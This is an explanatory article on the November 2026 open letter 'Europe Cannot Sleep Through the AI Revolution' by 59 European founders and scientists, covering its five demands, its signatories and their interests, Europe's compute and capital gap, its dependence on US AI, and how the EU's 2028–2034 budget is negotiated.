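# "Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution": the 2026 open letter of 59 founders and scientists

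## What does the letter say, and who signed it?

*An Urgent Call: Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* is an open letter from 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists to the leaders of the European Union. The signatories, who call themselves The54, think Europe is losing ground in artificial intelligence (AI) to the United States and China. They want simpler rules, more capital for growing companies, dedicated EU money for AI, new research institutes and a strategy that heads of government review every year. They released the letter to the press on 18 November 2026, eight days before the planned start of an extraordinary summit on the EU's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034 and is officially called the multiannual financial framework.

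The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), as it appears on the group's website, is addressed to the 27 heads of state and government and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The signatories begin by claiming that Europe's rivals have far more capital, compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models) and capacity to turn young companies into large ones, and that the gap widens every quarter. Without quick action, they write, Europe will lose its competitiveness and its technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to obtain and run key technology without needing permission from foreign firms or governments. They tie this warning to the budget talks, writing that whatever Europe does not secure in this budget will not exist before 2035. That is a little too strong, since governments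 can revise a long-term budget midway, as they did in 2024, although large sums are hard to move once a plan is in force.

Four institutions shape the EU's laws and long-term budget. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all legislation, including the long-term budget proposal, and manages most of the spending. Ministers from the 27 governments meet in the Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council", where they amend and adopt the Commission's drafts. The European Council, despite its similar name, is a separate body made up of the heads of state or government. It passes no laws, but it sets the EU's direction, and in practice its members strike the political deal on the long-term budget, which the Council must then adopt unanimously. The directly elected European Parliament makes most EU laws jointly with the Council, but it can only approve or reject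 the Council's text on the long-term budget, not amend it.

The signatories addressed heads of government, not the European Parliament. That was sensible, because these leaders bargain over how much money goes to AI and how much to farmers and poorer regions, and they were about to meet. Still, the budget cannot pass without the Parliament's consent. The signatories also want AI money written into two EU programmes, and the Parliament helps write the laws that set up such programmes. A majority of its members could push for a larger or smaller AI share than the leaders intended. In September 2024, fifty researchers and companies sent an earlier open letter on AI to European legislators and regulators, according to ANSA's *Businesses, researchers urge EU to change AI strategy* (2024).

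### The five demands

The signatories welcome the first Digital Omnibus, a package of Commission amendments meant to simplify EU digital laws, including the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. They want the Commission's review of the whole digital rulebook to end in binding simplification. They also want a "28th regime", an optional set of EU-wide company rules that a firm could choose instead of the national rules of one of the 27 member states, and common treatment of employee stock options, which let staff buy shares later at a price fixed in advance.

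This chapter is firm in tone but gives little detail. The signatories say that Europe must always protect safety and fundamental rights, but they do not name the AI Act or any duty they would remove. Someone who wants to repeal half the rules and someone who wants shorter forms could therefore both have signed it.

**Scale.** The signatories write that too many Europeans found their companies in the United States or move there in later funding rounds. To get more companies founded in Europe, they ask for flexible licensing of intellectual property, lighter regulation and access to compute. To keep those companies, they want pension funds and insurers to put savings into funds for scale-ups (young companies that have found customers and need large sums to grow). They also want a completed single market for capital and governments that act as anchor customers (large early buyers whose orders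 give a young company dependable income).

In the same chapter, the signatories call open data as important as compute or capital and ask for "legal certainty on the reuse of publicly available data". Most press summaries mention this request only briefly. Companies train AI models on very large collections of text, sound and images, much of it from the open web, and European copyright and privacy law both affect what they may use. The request is therefore partly about money and partly about whose permission a developer needs. Neither of these chapters mentions merger rules, but European Business Magazine's *Europe’s Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels* describes an appeal in which another group of chief executives pressed hardest on those rules.

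The signatories want money reserved for AI in the next edition of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and in the European Competitiveness Fund, a proposed EU fund that would merge 14 existing funding instruments and include a section for digital technology. They want the amount to be large enough to be "visible from Washington and Beijing" and to attract a multiple of that amount in private investment. Until the new EU budget starts, they want EU institutions to direct their existing IT spending towards European AI providers.

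The letter contains no specific sum, as IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) points out. The closest it comes is comparing the tens of billions of euros the EU has allocated to AI gigafactories with the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year. An AI gigafactory is a very large AI data centre that the EU, national governments and private investors pay for together, so the European figure covers a partly publicly funded programme, while the American figure covers a single year of corporate spending. The comparison gives a fair impression of the difference in scale, but it is not enough to calculate a budget line.

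Leaving out the figure probably made the letter easier to sign. It also makes the demand hard to refuse and easy to meet. A government could add a small budget line for AI to the Competitiveness Fund and say, with some justification, that it had done what The54 asked.

**Institutes.** The signatories write that Europe educates many of the best minds in AI, but too many of them do their best work for foreign companies. They ask the EU and its member states to jointly fund flagship institutions that work only on AI. These institutions would be governed independently on scientific merit, with guaranteed compute and close ties to European companies. Their model is ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers with several institutes.

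**Strategy.** The last chapter starts from the complaint that Europe cannot be satisfied with regulating technologies that others invented. According to IO+'s summary, the signatories want a standing AI competitiveness agenda with published targets for investment, compute, talent and adoption, which leaders would review every year. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita adds that the Commission and the European Council would have to set the targets (*„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI*, 2026, roughly "The List of 54: leading scientists and entrepreneurs call on Brussels to invest in AI"). There is some tension in the signatories asking leaders to commit publicly to numbers, including for investment, and answer for them each year, while offering none of their own.

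Journalists mostly reported the letter as a request for money. IO+ put the budget in its headline, and Rzeczpospolita listed dedicated AI funding as the first demand. In the letter, simplification comes first and funding third. The order may mean little, but only some of the five demands need funding from the long-term budget. Governments could create the 28th regime, harmonise stock options or let pension funds invest differently whatever happens at the budget summit, and the 2035 deadline does not apply to those measures.

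### Two dates and two head-counts

The group's website carries the date 15 October 2026, but Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*, dates the letter's release to Wednesday 18 November and writes that the signatories' press office sent it to the news site The Next Web. Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026) appeared the same afternoon, so 18 November is the relevant date for the public debate. Most likely, the group settled the text in October and held it back until the budget summit of 26–27 November was close, but this is a guess.

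IO+ notes that several of the letter's demands echo proposals made in October by Vittorio Colao, a former Italian minister, who also called for a 28th regime and more computing capacity. If the website's date is right, the letter and Colao's proposals date from about the same time, so neither necessarily borrowed from the other.

Sources disagree on the number of signatories. The name The54 comes from a plan for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, matching the number of member states, and the website still displays that sum. In the first sentence of the letter, the signatories describe themselves as 59 leaders. Rzeczpospolita reported that exactly 27 scientists and 27 founders and company heads had signed. Kostanic (2026), in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*, an article for the technology news site The Recursive, counts 30 entrepreneurs and 29 scientists. That matches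 the letter's total, so 54 appears to be the number planned and 59 the number who signed.

The phrase "59 tech leaders", which Stanciuc's headline made popular, is imprecise. Almost half of the group are scientists, one of the best-known signatories is an economist, and at least one of the entrepreneurs made his name in parcel delivery. Some of the scientists also run or have founded companies, so the categories of entrepreneur and scientist overlap.

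### Who is in the group

According to IO+, the website presents The54 as an informal, non-partisan collective that began as a grassroots effort. The organisers personally invited each signatory based on their record of building technology companies in Europe or researching AI. The list is now closed to new signatories.

Accounts of who started the letter differ in emphasis but are compatible. Rzeczpospolita treats it as a Polish initiative and names Piotr Sankowski as the person behind it. Sankowski is a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, directs the IDEAS Research Institute, and is the only scientist from Poland to have won four European Research Council grants. He told Kostanic that the group works in a distributed way and currently has no single leader or spokesperson. Kostanic places him in the core group that started the letter. Three of the best-known founders on the list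 are also Polish, and Interia Biznes' *Donald Tusk zapowiada szczyt w Warszawie* (2026) reported that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, responded by announcing an AI summit in Warsaw. But IO+, Stanciuc and Kostanic all report that the signatories come from all 27 EU member states.

The most famous signatory is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks. He led AI research at Meta for many years and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, an AI start-up. Philippe Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for a theory in which innovation drives growth. Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, helped develop some of the standard methods of machine learning and co-founded ELLIS. Sepp Hochreiter, who works in Linz, co-invented long short-term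 memory, a neural network design that was the usual choice for speech and text until the designs behind today's chatbots replaced it. Max Welling, a professor at the University of Amsterdam and former vice-president for technology at the chip company Qualcomm, founded CuspAI, a start-up that uses AI to look for new materials.

The signatories from business include Mati Staniszewski, who co-founded and runs ElevenLabs, which makes speech-generation software, and Anton Osika, who heads Lovable, a Swedish company whose product writes applications from plain-language descriptions. Jarosław Kutyłowski founded DeepL, the machine-translation company in Cologne, and Octave Klaba founded OVHcloud, a French firm that rents out computing and storage. Rafał Brzoska built InPost, which runs parcel lockers. Kostanic also lists founders less familiar in western Europe, such as Silvio Kutić of Infobip, a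 Croatian business-messaging company, and Hristo Borisov of Payhawk, a Bulgarian maker of software for managing company spending.

The list is impressive, and unusual in combining researchers with employers. Because the organisers chose whom to invite and then closed the list, the number 59 does not measure how many European founders or scientists agree. The list also does not show how many people declined to sign. Rzeczpospolita reports support from outside the group, including from Sebastian Kondracki, a co-creator of the Polish language model Bielik, but a handful of endorsements does not show how widely the letter's views are shared either.

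### What the signatories could gain

Some signatories would benefit, a few of them directly, if the EU did as they ask. Klaba's company, OVHcloud, sells computing capacity in Europe and would be an obvious candidate for orders if EU institutions moved their IT spending to European providers. DeepL sells translation, which the EU needs for its 24 official languages, and ElevenLabs could sell speech software to the same institutions. Both companies also need text and recordings to train their models, so clearer rights to reuse public data would lower their legal risk.

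The link is looser for capital but covers more people. If pension funds and insurers invested more in Europe's fast-growing private companies, firms such as Lovable could raise money on better terms, and their founders' shares would probably be worth more. LeCun's AMI Labs and Welling's CuspAI are in the same position, although both men appear in the debate mainly as scientists.

The researchers have their own stake in the institutes. Schölkopf directs the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, and the ELLIS Institutes are the only model the letter names. Sankowski runs a research institute that might host a flagship or at least share in its funds. Almost any AI scientist in Europe would benefit from durable funding and guaranteed access to compute. Aghion has no equally visible stake. His economics, in which newcomers displace established firms, fits the demands for easier company formation and growth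 capital better than the request that governments support "domestic champions".

These interests do not refute the case, and people without them would often know less. A founder who would profit from deeper European capital markets has usually tried to raise money in the existing ones and knows where it was hard. A machine-learning professor who wants more compute has watched colleagues leave for companies that have it. LeCun, whose best-known employer was American, is an example of the pattern the signatories complain about, so he is a relevant witness on why scientists leave.

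The signatories' experience doesn't prove the case either. They can know that a problem is real without knowing how large it is or whether public money would fix it, and they have a reason to lean one way on both questions. They have seen up close the companies that grew and the projects that lacked funds. They have less occasion to see what the same billions would have bought in health research or railways, and heads of government have to make that comparison.

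A 28th regime or common rules on stock options would be open to every company in Europe, including the signatories' future competitors, so self-interest explains their support for these demands less well. Self-interest better explains the demand to direct EU IT budgets to European AI providers. Relatively few companies could fill such orders, the heads of several of them signed the letter, and the cost would fall on public bodies that might have preferred a cheaper or better American product. The letter also does not define "European", so it is unclear whether companies with European founders and American investors or offices would qualify. The procurement demand needs the most independent support, but the letter devotes only one sentence to it.

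## How far behind is Europe in AI, and does it matter?

All five demands rest on the signatories' claim that Europe has only "a fraction" of its rivals' capital, compute and scaling capacity, and that the gap widens every quarter. The size of the gap and its growth are separate claims, and a figure that supports one may not support the other. The gap also depends on the rival. The United States is far ahead of Europe on nearly everything researchers have counted, while China's lead is much smaller, at least in hardware.

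### Compute

Kostanic reports that the EU had roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, and the United States about 72%. The estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that uses customs records and domestic production data to work out where AI chips end up, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI puts China's share at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. On these figures, the United States has about 14 times the EU's capacity, and China about twice the EU's.

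These estimates cover the whole period since 2022, so they cannot show a trend. They also count chips by location rather than by owner. A data centre that Microsoft builds in Sweden raises the EU's share, although an American company controls it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But a firm in Munich can rent chips in Virginia. Europeans therefore probably control less than 5% of the world's compute but can use more if the owners will rent it to them.

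Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit. Five per cent of that is about 850,000 chips, a lot of hardware but small for an economy of Europe's size. The same report counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This is a weaker measure than compute, because it compares the United States with each EU member separately and counts a small server hall the same as a giant AI site.

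The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) has the most useful public series on change over time. It adds up the reported capacity of the AI supercomputers in an Epoch database. The capacities below are in quintillions of calculations per second, and the EU's share is its part of the recorded world total.

| Date | EU capacity | US capacity | EU share of world | US capacity as a multiple of the EU's |
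|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 0.65 | 7.26 | 3.6% | 11 |
| January 2021 | 3.78 | 14.58 | 10.4% | 4 |
| January 2022 | 6.27 | 28.13 | 8.5% | 4 |
| January 2023 | 16.41 | 79.50 | 10.3% | 5 |
| January 2024 | 24.48 | 247.77 | 6.3% | 10 |
| December 2024 | 50.55 | 919.20 | 3.4% | 18 |
| July 2025 | 84.52 | 1,401.19 | 4.1% | 17 |

Europe's recorded computing capacity grew about fivefold between January 2023 and July 2025, while American capacity grew nearly eighteenfold. Almost all of the EU's relative decline happened in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI links the shift to the growing dominance of large American technology companies, which left traditional supercomputing countries such as Germany and France with marginal roles. But the EU's share has hardly changed since January 2020, when a handful of machines made up the whole total.

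The letter's "every quarter" is too strong, and "every year" would have been safer. In March 2025 the United States had about 19 times the EU's recorded capacity. By June the ratio had fallen to about 13, because European capacity jumped by 44% in a single month while American capacity barely changed. The jump probably came from one or two large machines. In July American companies added more than three times the EU's entire recorded capacity, and the ratio rose back to 17.

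The database covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity, and its Chinese figures are minimums. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyses an Epoch dataset with the same coverage, judges the overall distribution to be broadly representative. The data therefore seem good enough to show a fall from 10% to 4%, but not the small rise between December 2024 and July 2025.

Evidence for the period since then is thinner and consists largely of plans. The Federal Reserve economists used projects on record in mid-2025 to put planned American capacity at 39 times the EU's by the end of 2026 and 56 times by the end of 2027. The ratio would then fall to about 16 by 2030 because of a cluster of European projects. Companies often build less than they announce. If Americans finished only half of their planned total, the ratio at the end of 2026 would be about 19, slightly higher than in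 July 2025.

The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios about the continent's future with AI, is somewhat more hopeful. It estimates that Europe has roughly 5% of world compute, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. This estimate includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's own share would be lower. Based on existing and announced data centres, it projects that Europe's share will reach 8% in 2028 and then fall to slightly above 5% by 2031.

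Their near-term numbers look worse than that summary. They expect Europe to have around 2 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2026. The world started the year with about 30 gigawatts, and they estimate that this is growing around 2.2 times a year. At that rate, Europe's share at year-end would be closer to 3% than to 5%. They acknowledge that some announced sites may never open and that other plans are not yet public.

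Even if Europe's share of world capacity stayed constant, the absolute gap would grow. If world capacity is growing around 2.2-fold a year, as Europe 2031 estimates, Europe has to more than double its own every year to stay at 5%. The compute gap with the United States is very large. It widened sharply in 2023 and 2024, and since then Europe's share has probably been flat or falling.

### Capital

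American companies invested about five times as much in AI as European ones between 2020 and 2024, according to McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe’s AI adoption*. The US economy is larger than the EU's, but far less than five times as large. The figure doesn't show whether the gap widened or narrowed during those years, and it excludes the steepest rise in spending, which came later.

That rise is easiest to see in the capital spending plans of four companies. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total at the upper end is $740 billion, about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware says they spent in 2025. Some of this money is not for AI, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses, and some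 pays for data centres in Europe. Still, no group of European companies could have increased its investment by anything like $330 billion in a year, so the gap in capital has almost certainly widened.

Trade figures show the same trend, though it is milder than in the supercomputer data. The Federal Reserve economists tracked imports in three customs categories that include servers, graphics processors and their parts. By value, the United States imported 2.8 times as much of this equipment as the EU in the first half of 2022 and 4.8 times as much in the first half of 2025. The EU's share of world imports fell from about 10% to 8%. The categories also include ordinary servers unrelated to AI, which may explain the milder trend. Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, has described Europe as "quite behind" in the AI race. Zafar (2026) reports in *ASML CEO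 Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* that American buyers take 80% of advanced chips.

"Scaling capacity", the last item in the signatories' claim, has no agreed measure. It seems to mean late-stage funding, a large home market and customers willing to buy from young firms. The usual evidence that Europe is short of it is that founders move to America.

### Models and users

Europe looks weakest in the models themselves. Only one of the 64 top large language models is European, Soumaya Keynes writes in *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026). That is less than 2%, well below Europe's share of the world's compute. The count does not show how close that model comes to the best, or whether Europe had more entries a year earlier. But the writer Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the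 compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time.

Compute does not easily explain the difference, because Chinese developers have trained many of the world's leading models with perhaps one to two times Europe's stock of chips. The forecasters at Europe 2031 put China at about 11% of world compute by electricity use, but only around 5% by chip performance, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. The lower figure is about the same as Europe's share. Any figure for China is uncertain, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

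Part of the explanation is probably that American cloud companies own and run much of the AI hardware in Europe and rent it to all sorts of customers, whereas Chinese companies use theirs to train and run Chinese models. Duplicated effort may also play a part. In the headline of an interview with Sankowski, Kostanic says Europe has 35 national language models and none of them is competitive. If European governments divide their chips and researchers among dozens of projects, doubling those resources would mostly produce larger uncompetitive models. The letter calls for more compute and for flagship institutes, but doesn't mention ending or merging the national projects.

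Some evidence suggests that progress in AI does not depend only on money. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data, which a European laboratory could also do. However, matching a large model on several benchmarks is much easier than matching it on everything customers want, and the largest developers can clean their data too.

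Europe is doing better at using AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8% in 2023. That is fast growth, though Eurostat counts a firm that tries one chatbot in marketing the same as one that has rebuilt its production around AI. The US Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes and asks about a much shorter period, so we can't tell which side is ahead by comparing its percentages with Eurostat's. Differences within the EU are easier to interpret. In 2025 about 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian firms, although both could buy the same American products. Something other than the nationality of the models must be holding Romanian firms back, perhaps skills, firm size or the mix of industries.

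### What Europe has

Keynes thinks the EU is "much more than a passive spectator" in the AI boom, and the main evidence is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Dutch machinery output was 43% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, which The Straits Times attributes largely to ASML's success. Europe therefore earns money from the boom wherever the data centres are built. Europe 2031 expects around 700 of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to exist by 2031, and treats their supply as a main reason why the growth of world compute will slow.

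Puel (2026), in *L'Europe détient la clef de la course à l'IA*, argues that Europe holds the key to the AI race and is currently doing little with it. That is a fair description of ASML's position, but Europe would find this leverage hard to use. ASML builds its light sources in San Diego, and the American government has already used its influence over the supply chain to limit what the company sells to China. If the EU withheld machines, it would hurt its most valuable technology company and invite retaliation against European users of American software. ASML gives Europe a reason to be included in negotiations over chips, but it doesn't provide European companies with an AI model to sell.

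A few European AI companies have also raised sums that are large by European standards, which shows that at least some good companies can raise money in Europe. Mistral, a French developer of language models, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, with ASML as the lead investor. ElevenLabs, whose co-founder signed the letter, raised $500 million in February 2026. For comparison, Amazon plans to spend an average of about $600 million a day in 2026, so Mistral's round would cover a little over three days of that spending.

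Europe also has strong researchers, of whom the signatories are a good sample, although many others work for American companies.

### Is it dangerous to depend on American AI?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced ones. The models came back on 1 July, so European customers went nineteen days without them because of a decision in which no European government had a vote. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the order and adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request. On 30 June, Euronews published an opinion article titled *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026).

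The direct harm to Europeans was probably modest. They still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, and most could carry on with somewhat worse tools. There is no sign that the order was aimed at Europe. It matters more as a precedent. Before June, European officials' warnings that Washington could cut off access to AI were hypothetical. Now the questions are how often it could happen, how long it could last, and whether an American administration would deliberately cut Europe off during a trade dispute. A hospital or bank that had rebuilt its work around one model would struggle to go nineteen days without it.

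A less dramatic but perhaps more likely risk is delay. Lawfare also describes a voluntary framework under which American companies give their government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If officials sometimes ask for a narrower launch, as they did with GPT-5.6, foreign customers could regularly get the best models later than American ones. A delay of a few weeks would not matter to most firms, but it could matter in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both gain from having the newer model first.

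More data centres on European soil would not have helped in June, since nobody in Europe could have run Anthropic's models on them without Anthropic. The forecasters at Europe 2031 argue that they would help indirectly, because foreign governments and companies will hesitate to restrict a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. This argument is plausible for compute that Europeans own and Americans want to rent, but much weaker for an American company's data centre in France.

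A good European model would have helped, as would the ability to switch quickly to an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves and no government can recall from their machines. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the American leaders. Running them on European hardware would protect users against being cut off, though some public bodies would not accept a Chinese model. A European fallback of similar quality would cost far less than a world-leading one. In *An Urgent Call*, though, the signatories write about winning and competing, which is more ambitious than having a fallback.

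A coalition that includes Aghion, who also signed the letter, and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. It published its *Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. Europe 2031 uses the same share, a year later, in its optimistic scenario. World capacity in that forecast reaches about 370 gigawatts in 2031, so Europe would need about 55 gigawatts. The forecasters expect 21 gigawatts from existing and announced projects, and a 5% share implied roughly 1.5 gigawatts at the start of 2026. They add that chip factories are already working near their limits, so extra compute in Europe would mostly be compute that Americans did not get. To get the chips, European buyers would have to outbid the four companies with $740 billion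 to spend, or European governments would have to bargain for them.

The coalition gave Europe one year to act. In late November, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). None of the compute figures supports either deadline in particular, and all of them suggest that catching up by early 2028 is not realistic.

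### Build AI, or use it?

Keynes mentions a proposal to spend roughly €800 billion over three years on a European frontier model, and compares it to a jogger's dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. The sum is somewhat more than the four American companies plan to spend in 2026, and they will spend again in 2027. On this view, Europe should buy the best models from whoever makes them and put its effort into using them well. Most of the gains from electricity, for example, went to the factories and households that used it, and only a small part to the makers of generators.

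Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of what they buy. If construction adds so little in the country with most of the data centres, Europe has not lost much growth by building fewer. But Furman also calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", which weakens the case that adoption will pay off quickly. Most economists expect gains from adoption, but few have measured them, so the argument for adoption still depends on forecasts.

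The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* makes the political version of the case. It argues that building a domestic alternative for every technology is economically infeasible, and it defines sovereignty as "leverage and choice" instead of ownership. The leverage would come from Europe's market size and advanced manufacturing. The institute also has an interest here, since much of its funding has come from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The argument is still reasonable, but its weakness is that leverage works slowly. The size of the European market did not prevent the withdrawal in June 2026.

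Supporters of building AI in Europe have stronger arguments than national pride. A company that only buys AI is limited to what the seller offers, at the seller's price, which may rise once customers cannot easily leave. Countries that train frontier models also keep the people who know how to do it, and those people start new companies and can judge for a government whether a foreign model is safe to rely on. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) describes Europe as dependent on both countries, with too few chips, too little infrastructure and no home-grown models good enough to compete on equal terms. Europe therefore cannot easily get better terms from one supplier by threatening to switch to the other.

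Some of the caution about building comes from a suspicion that Americans are building too much. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. If demand falls short, the owners will have to rent out their chips at a discount, which will benefit Europeans who waited to build.

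However, customers are paying for AI. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), counts $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July, when professional forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. That is still small next to $740 billion of capital spending, so revenue must keep growing quickly to justify the investment, and it may well do so. A crash would make chips cheaper, but they would still be in America, under American export rules, and European investors who own shares in these companies would lose money.

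This uncertainty is perhaps a reason to treat chips differently from the sites that house them. Chips lose value within a few years, so someone who buys too early in a boom has to buy them again. Land, grid connections and permits take years to obtain but last for decades. Europe 2031 points out that some old industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland already have gigawatt-scale grid connections that could serve large data centres. Europe could quickly fill these sites with chips if the boom continued, and other industries could use the power if it ended.

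Most European firms will never train a frontier model, so they do not face a choice between building AI and using it. Four in five European firms did not use AI at all in 2025. If Romanian and Polish firms came closer to the Danish rate, Europe would probably gain more in the next few years than from one more entry on a list of 64 models. The letter treats adoption mainly as one of the targets that leaders should publish, which is surprisingly little attention for the part of the problem that Europeans could fix even if America had no chips to spare.

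## How much money for AI could the 2028–2034 budget hold?

In early December 2026, EU governments had not agreed a budget for 2028–2034, and no version under discussion appeared to reserve a sum for AI. The closest figure is the €51.5 billion over seven years that the Commission proposed for all digital technology within the European Competitiveness Fund. The latest compromise would probably reduce that sum. Horizon Europe would add research money, and some of that would certainly reach AI laboratories, but nobody has fixed how much.

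The54 wrote to heads of government, who negotiate the size of whole programmes. Ministers, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and Commission officials decide most of the AI spending later, in the laws that set up each programme and the work plans under those laws. A summit that went well for The54 would therefore make room for AI money but not guarantee any.

### How the EU makes a seven-year budget

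The Commission published its proposal on 16 July 2025. The package contained a regulation limiting what the EU may commit each year under four headings, a decision on where the revenue comes from, and draft laws for the individual programmes. Parliament and the Council still adopt a separate budget every year within these limits. The first heading covers poorer regions, farming and fisheries. Money for AI would come mainly from the second, "Competitiveness, prosperity and security", where AI would compete with defence, space, student exchanges and cross-border networks.

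Governments then bargain from a negotiating box, a draft of the eventual deal with the open points in square brackets. The country that holds the Council's six-month rotating presidency normally writes it. Denmark presented the first one in December 2025, without figures, and Cyprus added figures on 11 June 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026). The box binds no government, and Cyprus repeated the usual rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Draft wording that favours AI therefore guarantees little until the talks end. Ireland proposed a smaller compromise in October, and António Costa, the president of the European Council, presented his own box on 21 November.

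Because the deal must be unanimous, any of the 27 leaders can block it. Parliament must then consent by a majority of all MEPs, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Every member state must also approve the decision on revenue under its own constitutional rules.

Parliament and the Council write the laws for the individual programmes together, and no single government can veto them. In June 2026 ministers agreed a partial position on the Competitiveness Fund. The Brussels Times' *EU advances plan to consolidate funding tools, pushing clean tech, defence* explains that they left out the budget figures because those belong to the wider talks. Ministers also want a committee of government representatives to help steer the fund, according to Science|Business' *Council agreement on Competitiveness Fund would give EU governments a central role*. Once a law is in force, the Commission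 draws up work programmes and invites applications. A specific amount for, say, AI in hospitals is usually set at that stage.

If leaders miss their deadline, the treaties keep the 2027 ceilings in place until there is a new deal. However, most of the current programmes are due to end in 2027, and extending the old ceilings would not by itself create a Competitiveness Fund.

### What the Commission proposed

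The Commission wants to give the fund €234.3 billion. According to *European Competitiveness Fund*, the European Parliament's summary of the draft law, most of this would go to four "windows": €125.2 billion for security, defence and space, €51.5 billion for digital leadership, €26.2 billion for the clean transition, and €20.4 billion for health, biotechnology and agriculture. The remaining €11 billion would fall outside the windows.

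More than half of the fund would go to security, defence and space. Digital technology would get about 22%, which is still roughly five times what the two main digital programmes the fund would absorb have in the current budget. That money has to cover chips, networks, cloud services and cybersecurity as well as AI.

Horizon Europe would get €175 billion, up from €93 billion in the current budget. It would keep its own law and budget. But the Commission wants to tie its work closely to the fund's, so that a project could move from research to production without starting again with a new funding body.

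Since the day of the proposal, some reports have given a much larger figure for the fund. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes €410 billion Competitiveness Fund* has it in the headline, and Science|Business gives €409 billion. The difference is almost exactly the budget of Horizon Europe, whose €175.3 billion brings the fund's €234.3 billion to €409.6 billion. IPEX, a document exchange for EU parliaments, reproduces the list of 14 existing programmes behind the fund, and that list also includes Horizon Europe as a "self-standing programme". So the larger figure covers both programmes, and adding Horizon Europe to it counts €175 billion twice.

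Inflation causes a second confusion. Negotiators quote some sums in current prices, which include expected inflation up to 2034, and others in constant 2025 prices. Over the whole period the constant figure is about 11.5% lower, so the digital window's €51.5 billion is worth about €45.6 billion in 2025 prices. Costa's proposed total of €1.78 trillion in current prices is about €170 billion smaller than Cyprus's €1.73 trillion in 2025 prices, even though the nominal figure is higher.

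### Is any of it reserved for AI?

The Commission named no sum for AI in its proposal for the fund. In Horizon Europe, it wants a new strand within the European Innovation Council, the EU's funder of risky new technology, to support fields such as AI and microprocessors. Udice's *The latest developments in European negotiations* (2026), a briefing for French research universities, describes the strand but mentions no AI share. AI companies could apply to the strand, but they would compete with everyone else who has a disruptive idea.

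Governments have expressed support for AI, but their June position sets no amount for it because ministers left out all budget figures. When the Council of the EU collected comments on a draft of the fund's law, Malta observed that new recitals stressed the role of AI, supercomputing and quantum technology. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. They can influence how officials later interpret the law, but they don't allocate money.

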